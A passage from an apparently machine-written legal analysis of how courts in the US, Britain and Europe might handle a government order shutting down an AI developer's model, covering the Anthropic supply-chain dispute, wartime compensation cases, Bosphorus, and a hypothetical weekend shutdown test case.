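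The two cases suggest how quickly a developer challenging a shutdown order might get a ruling. Lin blocked the measures before her in less than three weeks. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to rule on a request for a temporary suspension, which it refused although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The judges were reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during a war, and contrasted such interference with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by Clearinghouse.

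The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help the government less in defending a shutdown, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer and Katsas called the dispute essentially contractual. An official who orders a company to stop serving everyone is acting as a regulator, so the government would need a different explanation for its decision, such as a real series of break-ins. The June export order would have been more vulnerable because, as Rozenshtein noted, Hegseth publicly celebrated it and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities.

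### Britain and Europe

British courts were once more generous about compensation than the US Supreme Court was in *Caltex*. In *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled 3–2 that the government had to pay for oil installations in Burma that British forces had destroyed in 1942 ahead of the Japanese advance. Parliament then abolished the right to compensation for such wartime destruction, including in past cases, through the War Damage Act 1965. That Act does not cover a peacetime AI emergency, but ministers would probably use the Civil Contingencies Act, which lets them confiscate property without compensation.

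Those ministers would still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights. Its First Protocol protects possessions but lets governments control their use in the general interest, if they strike a fair balance between the public and the owner. A government must normally pay a reasonable amount when it permanently takes property, but often need not pay when it only restricts how the property is used. Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes a similar distinction and requires fair and timely compensation when someone loses their possessions.

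The *Bosphorus* case shows how little protection this may give an innocent tenant. In 1993, Ireland enforced sanctions against Yugoslavia by impounding an aircraft that a Turkish airline had leased from Yugoslavia's national carrier. The airline had done nothing wrong and received no compensation. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights found the seizure lawful. A business sharing a closed Dublin data center with a dangerous model could expect a similar ruling, at least if the closure was short and officials had no easy way to spare the business.

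### The limits in the test case

Suppose officials in the test case have served their order by seven o'clock on Friday, and the developer's lawyers have found a judge. The lawyers should first argue that the officials lack authority, because a judge who agrees can lift the order that night. This argument would be strong against an order with no statute behind it, or one under IEEPA that identified no foreign interest. It would be much weaker if Congress had passed the House bill.

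Proof of retaliation could also defeat the order, but the lawyers would need evidence like the Pentagon's memo. The break-ins give officials an obvious reason to act even without a retaliatory motive, so a general free-speech argument would probably fail too. That argument might still persuade the judge to strike an unnecessary part of the order, such as a ban on discussing the incident publicly.

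The due-process argument would probably get the developer a hearing but not restore access to its model. The judge could require officials to hand over the unclassified evidence over the weekend and defend the order on Monday, while the servers stayed off. If the evidence was as weak as the developer says, the order might end at that hearing.

Claims for compensation would come later and would not affect what happened that night. The developer, the compute operator and the building's owner could all sue, but they would probably lose if the servers had only stood idle. Officials should be more careful with the copy of the weights, because the government could owe a very large sum if it used the copy for anything beyond the investigation.
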